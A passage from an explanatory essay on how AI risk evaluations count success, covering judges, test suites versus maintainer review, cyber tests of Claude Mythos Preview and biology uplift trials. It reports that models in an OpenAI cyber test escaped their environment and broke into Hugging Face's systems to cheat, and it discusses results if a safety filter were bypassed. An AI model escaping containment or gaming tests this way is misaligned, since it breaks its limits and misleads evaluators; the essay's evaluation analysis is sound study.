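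Counting only completed harm can also make an agent look safe when it is merely incompetent. To avoid this, *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tests phone-operating agents at the point where their next action decides whether the outcome is safe. The judge records whether the model acts safely, acts unsafely or does nothing useful, so an agent that couldn't find the right button isn't counted as safe.

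AI judges can do well on agent tests when each task has its own criterion. For *BARC-Bench* (2026), three people reviewed 300 runs that GPT-5.6 Sol had judged using a separate rubric for each task. Pairs of reviewers agreed 93.3% of the time, and the judge matched the reviewers' majority verdict 90.0% of the time. However, the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

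### Automatic tests and expert review

When the task is to write software, the judge is often a set of automatic tests that run the code and check what it does. Such tests are quick and consistent, but they check only what their author thought to test. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared them with expert review of the same code. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The people who originally did the work had also written tests for it, which the agent could not see.

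The agent passed the tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and asked whether the project could adopt them without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and only one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four, compared with 1.3 hours to do a typical task from scratch.

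Whether automatic tests or expert review is the better judge in a risk evaluation depends on the threat. Someone who wants a program that breaks into a computer doesn't need documentation or tidy formatting, so automatic tests may be closer to the right criterion. Expert review is more relevant to whether AI agents could take over the engineering at an AI company, where other people and agents have to build on the code.

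The 2025 study had only four passing submissions, too few to show how large the gap usually is. In a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the automatic tests, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark.

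The maintainers' acceptance rate was about 35 percentage points below the agents' test pass rate. They rejected some changes for poor style and others because the code broke something else or did not solve the problem. The agents could not respond to comments, which human developers normally can, so the gap does not show that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code.

The opposite error, in which the tests reject a valid solution, seems to have been rare. METR also had the maintainers review 31 changes, across 27 tasks, that had failed the tests, and found this error on only one task.

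Expert reviewers are imperfect judges too. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. This adjustment narrows the gap between tests and maintainers from about 35 percentage points to 24, and maintainers would still reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

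METR's adjustment is the correction formula with a TPR of 0.68 and an FPR of zero. It therefore assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should reject, and that the 32% of human work they rejected was good enough to accept. If the projects' standards had risen since that work was first accepted, some of those rejections would reflect the higher standards rather than errors, and the adjustment would make the models look better than they are by today's standards.

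## Which step towards harm is tested

Even an accurate judge can assess only the step that the evaluators chose to test. Three teams might each call their result a measure of chemical risk, even though one tested whether a model can answer exam questions about dangerous chemistry, another whether it will help someone who asks for a poison, and the third whether its instructions would work.

When someone misuses a model, four steps usually lead to harm. The model knows something dangerous, it answers the request instead of refusing, its help is good enough to complete a dangerous task, and the completed task causes harm. For a single attempt,

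P(harm) = P(knows) × P(answers | knows) × P(completes | answers) × P(harm | completes)

The bar means "given", and each factor covers only the attempts that passed every earlier step. The table gives invented figures for two models.

| | Knows | Answers | Completes | Harm follows | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.5% |
| Model D | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 5.4% |

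A knowledge test would rank C as the more dangerous model, but D is about eleven times as likely to cause harm.

No factor can be greater than 1, so the overall chance can't be higher than any single factor. Model C's knowledge score therefore sets an upper limit of 95% on the chance of harm, which is too high to be informative. A low score early in the chain is much more useful. If a model had only a 1% chance of knowing what a task requires, the chance of harm could be at most 1%. But this holds only if the testers got the model to show what it knows and the attacker can't get around the step, for example by finding the missing fact in a textbook.

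### Knowledge, defence and severity

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and scored three parts of this path separately:

- For knowledge, each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions.
- For defence, an AI attacker pressed each model for harmful help over five rounds of conversation, in 298 scenarios. An AI judge scored how well the model held out, from 0 to 100.
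- For severity, each model received 200 open-ended questions. The judge scored the answers it gave from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more complete and usable harmful content.

The knowledge score, θ, comes from a formula that allows for the difficulty of each question, b, and for lucky guesses among four options:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose θ equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly.

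Jin and colleagues argue that none of these scores can stand in for the others. The knowledge score alone overstates the risk, because a model may contain information that it refuses to share. The defence score alone can understate it, because a model that refuses most requests may give very usable instructions on the few it answers. The severity score alone doesn't measure risk, because it leaves out how often the model answers. The scores also have different units, so adding them together would be meaningless.

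Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, ranks very differently on the three. It came sixth of the 12 on knowledge (averaged over biology and chemistry) and tied for the best defence, but its answers were the most severe. The table compares it with three other models. "No answer" is the share of severity questions for which the user received no compliant answer.

| Model | Knowledge (θ) | Defence | No answer | Severity |
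|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.37 | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.40 | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.63 | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −3.07 | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 |

Multiplying severity by the share of questions answered gives an average over all the questions. For Claude Opus 4.8 this is 63.9, the third-lowest of the 12. But the model wrote a refusal to only 1% of the questions. For another 17%, the user received an empty reply, probably because a filter outside the model had removed the answer. If someone got round the filter and those answers were as severe as the rest, the average would rise to 77.2, the highest of the 12. The model's rank depends on whether the evaluator counts what the model writes or what reaches the user.

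The defence and severity tests used different questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.6 on defence while answering 82% of the severity questions. Many of those were technical questions with legitimate uses, so its severity score does not show what it would write if its defences failed in one of the attack scenarios. The judge also rated severity about 18 points higher than three human experts did, so the scores are more useful for ranking models than as absolute levels. The ranking is also uncertain near the top, because the margins of error for Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro overlap.

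### Five kinds of success for one model

The later steps are easier to test in computer security than in chemistry, because evaluators can let a model attack a practice system and check the result. An attacker needs to find a flaw in a program and then write an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to do something the program should prevent. Taking over a whole network may require a series of exploits.

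Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic has since released models that do better on its cyber tests. Several groups published evidence about Mythos Preview, and they counted different things as success.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic gave more results in the model's system card, a report on its testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

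Others were sceptical. Stanislav Fort wrote *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He works at AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, wrote *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Curl is a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In June, the research group Epoch AI compared the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

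| What counted as success | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting a flaw in a short piece of code | Fort | 8 of 8 small or cheap models (not Mythos Preview) |
| Finding unknown flaws in whole programs | Carlini and colleagues | Thousands that the model rated serious |
| Finding unknown flaws in curl | Stenberg | 1 that curl's developers accepted |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | Anthropic | 83% of 1,507 flaws |
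| Writing a working exploit for Firefox's script engine | Carlini and colleagues | 181 of 250 runs |
| Completing a simulated intrusion | AISI | 3 of 10 attempts |

The table omits Epoch AI's main result because that result combines about 15 tests, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

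Most of the rates in the table are conditional on earlier steps, which the testers supplied. Fort gave the models the right piece of code. The test of known flaws includes a description of each flaw, the Firefox test includes crashes that another model had already found, and AISI's simulation starts with access to the network. Multiplying these rates would not give the chance of a complete attack, because each test used different targets.

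### Writing exploits

The strongest evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance comes from exploits. In the Firefox test, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so in 181 of 250 runs, or 72%, and got partial control in another 29. The test ran without the browser's sandbox, which normally limits the damage from an exploit, so these were not attacks on Firefox as people use it.

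Almost all the successful runs relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. According to *Firefox 147*, a web page that transcribes Anthropic's charts, the share of runs with at least partial control went from 84% to 85.2%, while the share with full control fell from 72% to 4.4%. A team that counted partial control as success would conclude that the two flaws made almost no difference, but a team that required full control would conclude that nearly all of the model's success depended on them.

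The same pattern appears when Anthropic grades crashes by severity. Carlini and colleagues ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash from each on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest levels, a little over twice as many as Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, complete control of the program, ten times, and Opus 4.6 never did. The newer model looks like a moderate improvement if success means a crash, but if success means control, it could do something the older one could not.

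*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports two harder tests built by outside researchers. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs scripts, with security protections switched on. Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases. No other model gained full control in any case with the standard set-up, though one did in 2 cases with a company's private tools.

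ExploitGym has 898 known flaws, and a success counts only if the model used the flaw it was given. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 under that rule, but it gained control in 226 cases if any flaw counts. The stricter rule is better for measuring what a model can do with a particular flaw, but an attacker can use any flaw that works. Opus 4.6 had 15 successes under the strict rule and 36 under the loose one, so Mythos Preview's lead falls from about tenfold to about sixfold when any flaw counts.

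Even the strict count gives different success rates depending on the denominator. Dividing 157 by all 898 flaws gives 17%. The test's creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could lead to full control, so Epoch AI divided by 65% of the total and got 27%.

### Conflicts that disappear

Fort's results seemed to challenge Anthropic's directly. He took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small or cheap models. All eight spotted a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Fort concluded that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

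The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort told these models where to look and gave them hints. Fort had acknowledged that the tests did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview could search whole programs and then write exploits, so both sets of results can be true.

Fort's later tests give another reason to be cautious about "eight out of eight". He gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Three models reported a flaw every time, and only one correctly called the code safe every time. A model that reports a flaw in any code will always pass a test that contains only flawed code. In practice, someone would have to sort through its false alarms, which could take more work than finding the flaw by other means.

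Stenberg's report and AISI's are also compatible. A model may find little that is new in curl, which many people and AI tools had already examined, and still be able to take over a poorly protected network. Anthropic's own results also show that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate steps. Mythos Preview found a flaw in a widely used type of software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

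One dispute came partly from testing different versions of the same model. Some commentators argued that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

AISI's results fit this explanation. Its simulation The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The early version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as GPT-5.5. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower,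 which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

### The dispute about finding flaws

Even when they consider the same step, finding flaws, the parties disagree about whether Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models. Anthropic's system card describes a "step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". Epoch AI accepts the claim for exploitation but finds the size of the advance in discovery unclear, and Stenberg saw no evidence in curl of a step-change in discovery.

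Anthropic's main evidence is the number of flaws. Carlini and colleagues reported thousands that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical in severity. Security contractors checked 198 of the reports and gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. This agreement supports the ratings, but it doesn't show how many of the flaws earlier models would have found with the same effort. Carlini and colleagues called Opus 4.6 "extremely competent" at finding flaws, though they said Mythos Preview finds more, and more serious ones.

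Epoch AI also counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations published. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, so more searching, rather than better searching, could explain much of the rise. Epoch AI found no good public test that could separate the two. Most tests of exploit writing can't do so either, because they give the model the flaw's location.

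In curl, the model reported five "confirmed" security flaws. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity flaw, judged three to be false alarms and classed the last as an ordinary bug. Epoch AI's summary lists four false alarms because it includes the ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months.

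This comparison puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage because the earlier tools had already removed the easier bugs, as Stenberg acknowledges. It also rests on one scan of one program, which someone else ran for him. The curl result is good evidence that Mythos Preview did not make earlier tools obsolete on heavily checked code, but much weaker evidence about ordinary software that nobody has searched with AI.

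A fair comparison would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same unsearched code, and have the same people check both models' reports. The older model might find nearly as many flaws. Mythos Preview could still be more useful. Epoch AI judges that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at telling which flaws matter, both of which save time for the people who fix them.

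### Isolated steps or whole attacks

Critics of tests like the Firefox one object that a score on an isolated step overstates the danger, because an attack can fail at any step and the testers have usually removed several of them. For example, in AISI's tests, the early version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that each test a specific skill, but it completed the whole attack in The Last Ones only 30% of the time. On average, it got through 22 of that attack's 32 steps.

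Even that figure is for an easy target, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Anthropic's system card gives the same caveat, so neither organisation's result supports a claim about such systems.

A score on one step also doesn't show how much that step holds attackers back. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) recommends mapping test results onto complete attacks and looking for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest. If a model raises an attacker's chance of success at an easy stage from 90% to 99%, the whole attack becomes only 1.1 times as likely to succeed, whereas raising the chance at a hard stage from 1% to 10% makes it ten times as likely.

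Different attackers are held back at different stages. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy research centre CSIS, compares an attacker's existing skills and resources to the rungs of a ladder, with AI adding some of the missing ones. Help with planning an experiment may be useless to a novice without materials but valuable to a laboratory that has them. The same test score can therefore indicate different levels of risk, depending on who uses the model.

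But tests of whole attacks have the opposite weakness, because failure at one step can hide the model's ability to do the others. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a model has a 95% chance of success at each of nine steps and a 2% chance at the other. Working alone, it would complete about 1.3% of attacks. If a person did the hard step for it, the figure would be 63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that cyber tests can understate real risk in this way, when a model fails at something a human could easily handle.

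Cooling Tower, for example, simulates an attack on the kind of network that runs industrial equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview never completed the simulation because it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so its failure is almost no evidence about how it would have handled the industrial part.

Weak tools can lower the score just as much. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of one type of flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better software, and it exploited 71% with one attempt at each flaw and 100% with several, so the 5% was far too low to serve as an upper limit on what the model could do.

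Testers sometimes choose to accept such understatement. To estimate how fast cyber abilities are growing, AISI gives models simple tools and caps how much text they can process on each task, which keeps results comparable over time. Without the cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a limit to their abilities. The cap in the network simulations was 40 times higher, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that cap.

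So success on an isolated step is weak evidence that a real attack would work, and failure on a whole attack is weak evidence that a model is safe. Results are more useful when evaluators also report how far each attempt got and where it stopped. AISI reports some of this, giving the average number of steps completed in The Last Ones and the part of Cooling Tower where the model got stuck. With a record of every attempt, readers could see whether the model failed at a step a human accomplice could have done, and could apply a different success criterion to the same attempts.

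A completed attack is much stronger evidence, and at least one has happened outside a simulation. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its internal cyber tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. This shows that models can break into a real company's systems, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody set it up as a test or counted failed attempts.

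## How large an effect counts as a danger

A model that can do a dangerous task may still add little danger if people could do as well with a search engine. Evaluators check this with an *uplift trial*, in which one group of people attempts a task with an AI model and another attempts it without one. People are usually assigned to the groups at random. *Uplift* is how much better the group with the model does. The best-known trials concern biology, because developers and governments fear that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

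### What the organisers have to choose

The organisers first choose a *primary endpoint*, the outcome that decides whether the trial counts as finding uplift. If the task has several stages, they could count the people who finish all of them or score how far each person gets.

Measuring an effect also requires a comparison group. Anthropic measures biological uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a steady rise. If three successive models each raise people's success rate by half over its predecessor, none doubles it, but together they more than triple it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends also having the model do the task alone, which shows whether people add anything to its work or merely pass it on.

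How large an effect looks depends on whether the organisers express it as a ratio or a difference. A rise from 1% to 3% triples the success rate but adds only 2 percentage points, while a rise from 50% to 60% adds 10 points but multiplies the rate by only 1.2. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio. If some people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it, the ratio is infinite, and they treat that as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. But a comparison group of 60 could easily have no successes when the true rate is 2% or 3%, so one lucky success in the model group could set off the warning.

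A *significance test* calculates how likely a result at least this large would be if the model made no difference. By convention, a result is significant if that probability, the *P value*, is below 5%. The test does not show whether the effect is large enough to matter, so the organisers have to choose the smallest effect that would worry them. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold improvement as an example, and recommend recruiting enough participants to have a 95% chance of detecting the chosen effect. They set that figure high because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm.

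### Uplift not shown and uplift ruled out

In an invented trial, 60 people attempt a task with a model and 60 without. Nine succeed with the model and six without it, or 15% against 10%. The difference is 5 points, and its approximate 95% interval is

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85/60 + 0.10 × 0.90/60) ≈ 0.05 ± 0.12

The interval runs from −7 points, which would mean the model makes people less likely to succeed, to +17. Because it includes zero, the result is not statistically significant. If the model made no difference, the model group would still get nine or more of the 15 successes about 29% of the time.

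Now suppose the developer has promised to add safeguards unless a trial rules out uplift of 10 points or more. The interval extends well past 10, so the trial has not ruled out an effect that large. The developer therefore has to add the safeguards, even though the trial did not show uplift.

The table adds three more invented trials, which give every combination of the two answers.

| People in each group | Successes with model | Successes without | Interval for uplift, in points | Significant? | 10 points ruled out? |
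|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 6 | −7 to +17 | No | No |
| 200 | 36 | 20 | +1 to +15 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 110 | 100 | −2 to +4 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 150 | 100 | +2 to +8 | Yes | Yes |

"No significant uplift" would describe both the 60-person trial and the one with 110 successes against 100, but only the larger trial is reassuring. In the last row, the model almost certainly helps, but by less than the developer cares about. That row has the same success rates as the first, so both answers changed only because the number of participants did.

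Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers follow a non-significant result with an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the plausible effects all lie within limits set beforehand.

### The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4 study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early uplift study of GPT-4, then the company's leading model. In the study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students researched five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists' version did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders who did not know which participants had the model scored each answer from 1 to 10.

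With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that it was not statistically significant.

That verdict depended on a *Bonferroni correction*, which reduces the risk that one of many comparisons will look significant by luck. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. The correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each of ten would need a P value below 0.5%. OpenAI made ten comparisons for accuracy alone (five tasks in each of two groups) and also compared the groups on four other measures. It acknowledged in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so made no correction, the difference would have been significant.

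Marcus argued that total accuracy was the obvious thing to test, because the study was about whether a model makes people more accurate. He has the better case here. Correcting for multiple comparisons makes sense for identifying which of the five tasks GPT-4 helped with, but it is a poor way to tell whether GPT-4 helped at all. A test of total accuracy is more convincing, though, if the researchers commit to it before seeing the data, and Marcus called for a larger follow-up with a single test registered in advance.

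Two of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. One is that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which he compared to five coins all landing tails, a 1-in-32 event. But coin flips are independent, and the same people did all five tasks. If the GPT-4 group happened to include more skilled biologists, it would tend to do better on every task even if GPT-4 didn't help.

Marcus also pointed out that on one task, 4 of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 reached OpenAI's level of concern, compared with 1 of 25 without it. He read this as a possible fourfold increase. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about 17% of the time. Corrections for multiple comparisons are also meant to guard against picking one striking result out of ten.

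OpenAI had set that level of concern at 8 out of 10. Marcus called the cutoff arbitrary and objected that cutoffs throw away information. They do, but a cutoff can still be the better measure if only a nearly complete answer is dangerous, since a rise from 2 to 4 would then not matter. The choice of cutoff affected the verdict less than the correction did. OpenAI also tried a cutoff of 7 and got much the same result, a moderately large but non-significant gain for the biologists. Too few people scored 9 or 10 on most tasks for those cutoffs to be useful.

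The scoring may have hidden some uplift too. Walsh (2024) pointed out that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, so they could score about the same as someone who found nothing. Walsh also described a study from the same period by RAND, a research organisation, in which 15 teams of three planned biological attacks. It found no significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot. But an extra team with long experience of language models scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams, so the choice of participants could matter more than access to a model.

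Even a statistically significant result would not have shown that GPT-4 was dangerous. OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and a gain of 0.88 points on a grading scale does not translate into a probability of an attack. The study also assessed only written answers.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial, run in the summer of 2025, that tested novices on hands-on laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using materials chosen to be safe. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as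 well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters.

The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so, compared with five without. The table gives this result and three others that suggest uplift. The P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from the models.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | P value |
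|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture task, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture task, full attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | – |

The significant result in the third row is less reliable than it looks. It covers only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, and because they were selected after random assignment, the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Hong and colleagues also did not correct for testing four individual tasks, because they considered each a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a P value below 0.0125, so a team that followed OpenAI's approach would have reported no significant uplift anywhere in the table.

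The pooled estimate comes from a statistical model of all five tasks that Hong and colleagues fitted after the trial. It gives about an 86% chance that AI models help with a typical task of this kind. People with AI models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. These steps are not independent, because someone who drops out early in a task misses every later step. Still, the results suggest that the models helped people get started and make progress, which a count of finished workflows would miss.

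How much uplift the trial rules out depends on whether uplift is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. For the primary endpoint, an interval suited to small counts runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so the trial would pass the invented rule that requires ruling out an uplift of 10 points. It would fail a rule that requires ruling out a doubling, because the interval for the ratio reaches 2.62. That interval does exclude a fivefold increase, the example that Vaccaro and colleagues give. The rule in points is easy to meet here because so few people finished in either group that even doubling a 6.6% completion rate would add less than 7 points.

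The low completion rates also left the trial with little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. Given the internet group's actual rate, they calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, over four times as many as this one had, for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

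### Why a computer-based study found more

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found large uplift with models from the same period. Novices answered difficult biology questions and did computer-based design work, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

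The two studies are compatible because they measure different steps. Finding the right answer on a screen comes before carrying out a procedure at a bench, and a test of the model's own knowledge measures an even earlier step. Zhang and colleagues' result is good evidence that models gave novices access to expert information, but it doesn't show how many of those novices could have used the information in a laboratory.

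Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, and the models often did better than the novices who used them. On one test of practical virology, novices with models scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Some of that gap reflects newer models, but novices would probably have gained more if they had learned to use the models better. An uplift trial measures the model together with its users' skill, and both can improve.

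Many people attributed the laboratory trial's null result to a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that comes from doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also contributed. They and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on one task whose first step, choosing materials and a method, needs only a computer.

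In the original coding, 56 people in the model group had requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to complete the task. That made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used those. Only 29 people had used both suitable materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Measured against those 29, the success rate in the hands-on part was 41%.

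The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, since the people who planned correctly may also have been better at hands-on work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes their study found, so a repeat of the trial could find more uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Trials of newer models

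Developers' own trials have mostly been small tests of written plans. For Claude Opus 4, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons, with or without the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists this trial and none for the six other developers it covers. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that, based on this and other tests, the company could not rule out enough uplift to require the stricter safeguards its policy calls ASL-3. Anthropic therefore released the model with those safeguards in 2025.

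In its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons background to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. But Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would count as notable, so it judged the improvement too small to meet its threshold.

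Groups this small also make comparisons between models unreliable. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been less useful for this task, but chance or slightly different schedules could also explain the difference.

A second trial of Mythos Preview used a different kind of endpoint. Ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and Anthropic would have counted even one plan as notable if graders judged it both likely to work and much improved by the model. No plan qualified. Like counting any success in several attempts, this endpoint suits a threat in which one success is enough, but a model is more likely to meet it when more people take part.

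Anthropic's later conclusions are less certain. Its biological and chemical thresholds are CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. According to an outside review by MCNAIR, Anthropic again concluded that the next version, Mythos 5.1, had not reached CB-2.

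In November 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, but they rated no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), asks developers to answer that question in their reports on automated biology tests.

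### Precaution alongside a null result

Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The laboratory trial then found no significant uplift, but this does not necessarily mean that the companies had overreacted.

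But the companies said they could not rule out dangerous uplift, while the laboratory trial had not shown any. Both can be true of the same data, as in the invented trial with 60 people in each group. The laboratory trial's interval includes more than a doubling. The companies also acted before Hong and colleagues published, and they had to consider skilled attackers and models still in development as well as novices using the models of mid-2025.

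The null result still counts strongly against the fear that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. About 95% of participants with access to the models did not finish the core tasks.

A weakness of the precautionary rule is that poor evidence is enough to trigger it. Suppose a trial has ten people in each group and half of each group succeeds. The difference is zero, but the 95% margin is about 44 points either way, so the trial can't rule out a large uplift. A company that adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out uplift would have to add them after any trial this small, even if the model were harmless. The opposite rule, which counts a model as safe until a trial shows significant uplift, is worse because a developer could pass by keeping its trials small. Under the precautionary rule, a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards has to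 run a bigger trial. If half of each group succeeded, it would need about 190 people per group to bring the margin below 10 points.

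## Putting two evaluations on a common basis

When two evaluations disagree, people tend to argue about who is right before they know how much of the gap would remain if both teams had counted the same thing. Finding that out takes five steps:

1. Check that both teams examined the same object, meaning the same version of the plant or AI model with the same equipment or tools.
2. Write the two sets of criteria side by side.
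3. Map the outcomes, so that each category in one evaluation has a counterpart in the other.
4. Re-run one evaluation under the other's criteria, or rescore its records.
5. Attribute what remains to data, judges or mistakes.

The cheap steps come first. Re-running a large model can take weeks, and that work achieves little if the teams had examined different versions.

### Four assessments of one reactor design

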